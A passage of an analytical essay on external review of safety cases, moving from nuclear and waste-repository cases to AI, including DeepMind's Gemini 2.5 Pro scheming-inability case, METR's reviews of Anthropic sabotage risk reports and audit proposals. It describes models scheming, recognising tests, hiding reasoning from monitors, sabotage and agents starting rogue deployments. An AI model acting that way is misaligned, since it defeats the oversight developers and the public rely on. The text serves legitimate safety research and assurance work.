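HYDROCOIN is the clearest example of an error caused by ignorance rather than self-interest. The teams had nothing to gain from overestimating the salt, yet they made the same mistake. Conflict-of-interest forms or a change in who paid would not have helped, but a reviewer who worked through the boundary condition from first principles could have caught the error.

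Before the Fukushima accident, geologists knew about the tsunami hazard and TEPCO's engineers had used that knowledge to estimate a wave height above the design height, but the regulator did not ask for the estimate. More expertise on the subcommittee would not have solved this, since Satake was already a member. A duty to send the regulator any estimate above the design height within weeks might have solved it, without anyone having to decide which seismologists were right.

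Incentives and ignorance are hard to separate completely, because people with something to lose can choose not to find out. A company that asks for three more years of study may want the answer or may want the delay, and outsiders can't tell which from the request. TEPCO's quick response to earthquakes suggests that it was not indifferent to safety, but the 2007 earthquake had affected one of its own plants, whereas the last great tsunami on the Fukushima coast had happened more than a thousand years earlier.

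Yucca Mountain shows that an organisation's self-interest does not always determine its assessments. DOE had as strong an interest in finding the mountain dry as TEPCO had in a low estimate of tsunami height, but DOE's own contractors reported the wetter results and its later assessments used them. DOE had not yet built the repository and could respond by relying more on corrosion-resistant waste packages, whereas TEPCO would have had to alter an operating plant.

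## External review of safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI have as strong an interest in a favourable safety assessment as DOE or TEPCO had. The worst outcomes are also just as hard to test, because nobody can give a model a real chance to cause a disaster. Developers instead set it milder tasks in an isolated computing environment. Someone then has to judge what the scores imply about the same model working inside a company with access to code and tools, which is much like applying a Kd measured on crushed rock to solid bedrock.

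Expert judgement is in some ways harder for AI models than for rock, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Conclusions also go out of date within months, because the developer is trying to make the next model more capable.

### An argument from inability

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They argued that the model could not do severe harm even if its aims were bad.

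The argument has two parts. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model has the required abilities is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If either ability is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Much of the reassurance therefore comes from the assumption that severe harm requires both abilities, which rests on judgement and not on the tests.

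Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. That is a tiny fraction of the time Finland's regulator and its experts spent on one waste repository. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

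### The Assurance 2.0 method

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Each argument needs a stated reason why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, and each piece of evidence needs an explanation of why it supports its claim. Where an argument relies on a standard technique, the author cites a "theory", which explains why the technique works and under what conditions. A reviewer can then check whether those conditions hold.

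Reviewers record their doubts as defeaters. The author must answer each one, or assess the remaining risk and justify accepting it. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

The six reviewers first studied the method, then read DeepMind's paper separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them. Then, in a more structured reading, they checked the purpose and scope of the case, drew a model of the system it was supposed to cover, and worked out for themselves how an AI inside the company might cause severe harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters, and then criticised the other's list. Others looked for counter-examples, read the literature DeepMind had cited, and weighed the test results.

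Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will happen. The approach resembles Calogero's proposal for a red team at the Large Hadron Collider, except that these reviewers did not work for the developer.

### What the reviewers found

The first problems concerned the safety case's scope. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but discussed only harm through scheming in the text. The paper did not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could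 not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research.

They then looked for counter-examples to the first branch. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses, without anyone having to hide anything. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

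Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case is a true counter-example. A colleague could approve a harmful change by mistake whether or not its author meant harm, so the case is relevant even if DeepMind replies that it was an accident and the safety case was about deliberate harm. The example also came from outside AI research, where DeepMind's authors had less reason to look.

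DeepMind also cited two works for its claim that experts agree severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but they supported it less than DeepMind had suggested. One supported the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but did not specify how much. DeepMind did not mention that the other also described failures that require no awareness.

The 11 tests of situational awareness gave much less information than 11 independent tests would have. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests, just as a panel whose members make correlated errors is effectively smaller than its headcount. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

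Two members of the team judged the strength of the results using confirmation theory, in which evidence supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it would fail only 5 per cent of the time. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that the ability was absent should become 95 per cent confident after seeing a failure. If a model with the ability would instead fail half the time, perhaps because it gives up too easily, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 66 per cent. The reviewers gave no such figures because they considered the inputs too subjective and the tests too closely related. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the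 abilities that would matter in real use.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. That is to DeepMind's credit, though it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The overlap cannot be used to estimate how many flaws remain, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before making their own.

The three counter-cases challenged DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on testing the product without also checking the organisation behind it. In the first, Barrett and colleagues wanted other kinds of evidence as well as tests, because no developer can run enough trials. Safety engineers may want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion, and even three billion representative trials without a failure would support that figure with only 95 per cent confidence.

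### Which steps helped, and DeepMind's side

Barrett and colleagues found weighing the evidence the least productive step. The two people who did it thought it had made them look at the tests from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. The team skipped the check on cited theories because DeepMind had cited none. It also did not assess overall confidence, since doing so makes little sense while defeaters remain unanswered.

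The reviewers credit the structured method with bringing out important concerns, but their own account shows that many of these were already in the notes from the first, unstructured reading, at least once the team combined everybody's notes. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more at that stage. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 just beforehand, so it may have helped even then, but there was no second team without it for comparison. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, which gave the team an intellectual leaning towards the method rather than a conflict of interest.

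The review team based its recommendations on what it had lacked. A developer should state which decision the safety case supports, define the system and its setting, say which parts of the argument are weakest, and specify what would make the case expire. Reviewers should form their own view of the hazards before reading the developer's. The organisation should be the named author, partly because criticism is easier to give and receive when it isn't aimed at individuals. The team also wanted continuing contact with the developer, which might have let it reject the case early and ask for the missing material before spending weeks on the rest.

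The review thanks Phuong for clarifying the main claim but includes no reply from DeepMind. DeepMind might reasonably object to the standard the reviewers applied. They judged the paper as support for a release decision, although they were unsure that this was its role, and they acknowledged that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. The timing also limited what DeepMind could do with the criticism, because the review appeared almost a year after the paper and DeepMind had expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

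### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed risk reports by the developer Anthropic. These reports resemble safety cases because they give evidence for claims about how little risk the company's models pose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

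Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it and further evidence on request. METR also asked the company to complete a checklist of the assumptions the review would depend on. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, a volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, but the procedure is good because it can expose the kind of knowledge that stayed in private e-mails at Yucca Mountain.

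The checklist led to an important correction. A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only if training has not taught the model to leave things out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the published version could hardly have found this error.

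METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published that May, covered the risk that the same model could automate research and make progress too fast for society to manage safely.

| Review | METR's view of the main conclusion | Main weakness | Effect of revisions |
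|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Agreed | Overconfidence that the model could not hide its reasoning | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage | Agreed | Doubt whether the tests would reveal hidden goals | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
| May 2026, automated research | Agreed, but only with outside evidence | Reliance on a staff survey | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

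METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but its criticism of the evidence became stronger. In March it marked itself "Uncertain" about one of four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. In May it concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, based on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

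Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers that suggested it might. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

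Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, which would have biased the result even if the follow-up had been neutral. Someone who had wrongly answered "unlikely" had no such chance to reconsider. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so all 16 respondents could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for less than 1 per cent.

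Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments. Bertetti had reacted similarly to the calculation errors at Forsmark.

METR agreed in March and May partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks, and then months, without a major incident or signs that it was automating research. This is reasonable evidence about what the model can do but, like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, it is less reassuring about rare disasters. It also came only after the release, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release the model.

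### Who controls the review

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR relies mainly on donations, and neither sabotage review mentions a fee. But even a financially independent reviewer may depend on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes a review can share less next time.

Anthropic could also check METR's text before publication. In 2025 they had an informal understanding that this check was to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. In the 2026 reviews Anthropic had an explicit right to veto publication but did not use it. The only edit was to one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future arrangements to allow redactions but no general veto, which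 would bring them closer to peer review under NUREG-1297.

On 29 April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could request an external review and had to approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement on selection by management alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, and that it should at least do so next time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that such reports still relied largely on what the company said about itself.

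*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological risk sections of the February report. Expert review of the safety argument might not have revealed the gap, and an ordinary QA audit of whether the filters were running would have been a more direct way to find it.

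METR has also begun to make its own assessments, choosing the question itself instead of responding to Anthropic's as it did in the earlier reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This is compatible with METR's view that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, since a small rogue deployment might soon fail.

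### A proposal for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside auditors examine whole companies and not just individual models. Auditors would check the developer's safety claims and compare its practices with the law, company policy and good practice elsewhere. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when these no longer held, which would help with models that change every few weeks.

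Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels in practice.

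To protect auditors' independence, companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

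Share ownership is harder to deal with than fees. AI developers pay many employees partly in equity, and former employees are an obvious source of qualified auditors. A former employee with a large shareholding still has it after a two-year cooling-off period, and a damaging audit could reduce its value. Shares in a rival company could bias the auditor against the developer. Disclosure would reveal these interests but not remove them. An audit firm could exclude shareholders from work on that company and its main competitors, but in a small field this might leave few people who understand the systems. The NRC faced the same difficulty with its funding criterion.

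Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI systems helped write the proposal, and these organisations could gain work if developers adopted it. Its recommendations on demand for audits therefore deserve close scrutiny, though people without such experience would probably have written a less practical plan.

### The law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no American state yet has an audit requirement in effect. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest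 general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require published frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

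The value of external audits will depend on whether auditors can question a developer's framework or only check that the developer followed it. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. But an auditor who can only check compliance will have trouble finding a breach if the framework says just that a company "may consider" a pause in development. The QA auditors at Yucca Mountain had a similar problem when the procedures themselves were at fault.

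### A small field with common assumptions

Legal independence will not prevent auditors from sharing developers' assumptions. The people who write about AI assurance often work together. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, for example, helped to conceive the DeepMind review and co-wrote the auditing proposal, the study of 12 frameworks and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Charles Foster and Michael Chen, who co-wrote METR's March 2026 review, also co-wrote the auditing proposal. Such overlaps are not improper and occur in every small field, but they mean that four publications may contain fewer than four independent opinions.

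Threat models can spread in the same way as the lists of features, events and processes for waste repositories. Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and the March 2026 review covered eight. METR questioned the evidence on several of them, but both times it accepted that low risk across the list meant low risk overall. The two organisations could agree on this even if both had overlooked another way. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

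The reviewers of DeepMind's case did better on this point because they listed the hazards themselves first. Their list included harm from ordinary mistakes, such as an employee giving an AI agent more permissions than it needs. Several members of the team knew safety engineering, which probably made them quicker to think of accidents than people trained in AI research. They also had their own assumptions, including that methods from aviation and car manufacturing suit AI.

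Developers and external reviewers can also rely on similar tests. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model remained well below the company's own engineers in AI research, and cited METR's testing as consistent with that conclusion. METR's testing is useful support if its tasks differ enough from Anthropic's. If both sets of tasks consist mainly of well-defined software problems, both organisations could misjudge the model's ability at open-ended research in the same direction.

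Reviewers also have less accepted practice to use as a standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing risks from frontier AI. That lack of consensus makes technical review harder but may help peer review, because an organiser can put both sides of an open disagreement on a panel.

### Language models as reviewers

Developers already use AI to check some of the evidence behind their safety claims. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, did much of the grading in several tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews of this kind, ideally with people checking their judgements, so that one model's blind spot would matter less.

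How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across companies, and these are the models a developer would want as reviewers.

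Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and agree on a wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so about 2 per cent of their agreed answers would be wrong. Now suppose they tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. About 9 per cent of their agreed answers would then be wrong, although each model would still get 20 per cent of the questions wrong.

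In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. Using Opus 4.5 to grade Opus 4.6 is therefore a poor way to find errors that both models share, even if it is convenient and usually accurate.

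In the 2026 experiments with AI-written programs, using different models likewise helped but left many shared failures. Most of these measurements come from exam questions and short programs, and nobody knows how well they apply to judging a long safety argument. Until somebody measures that, it would be sensible to give the models different evidence and separate tasks, as in the software inspection experiments, and to have people check a sample of the items all the models agree on.
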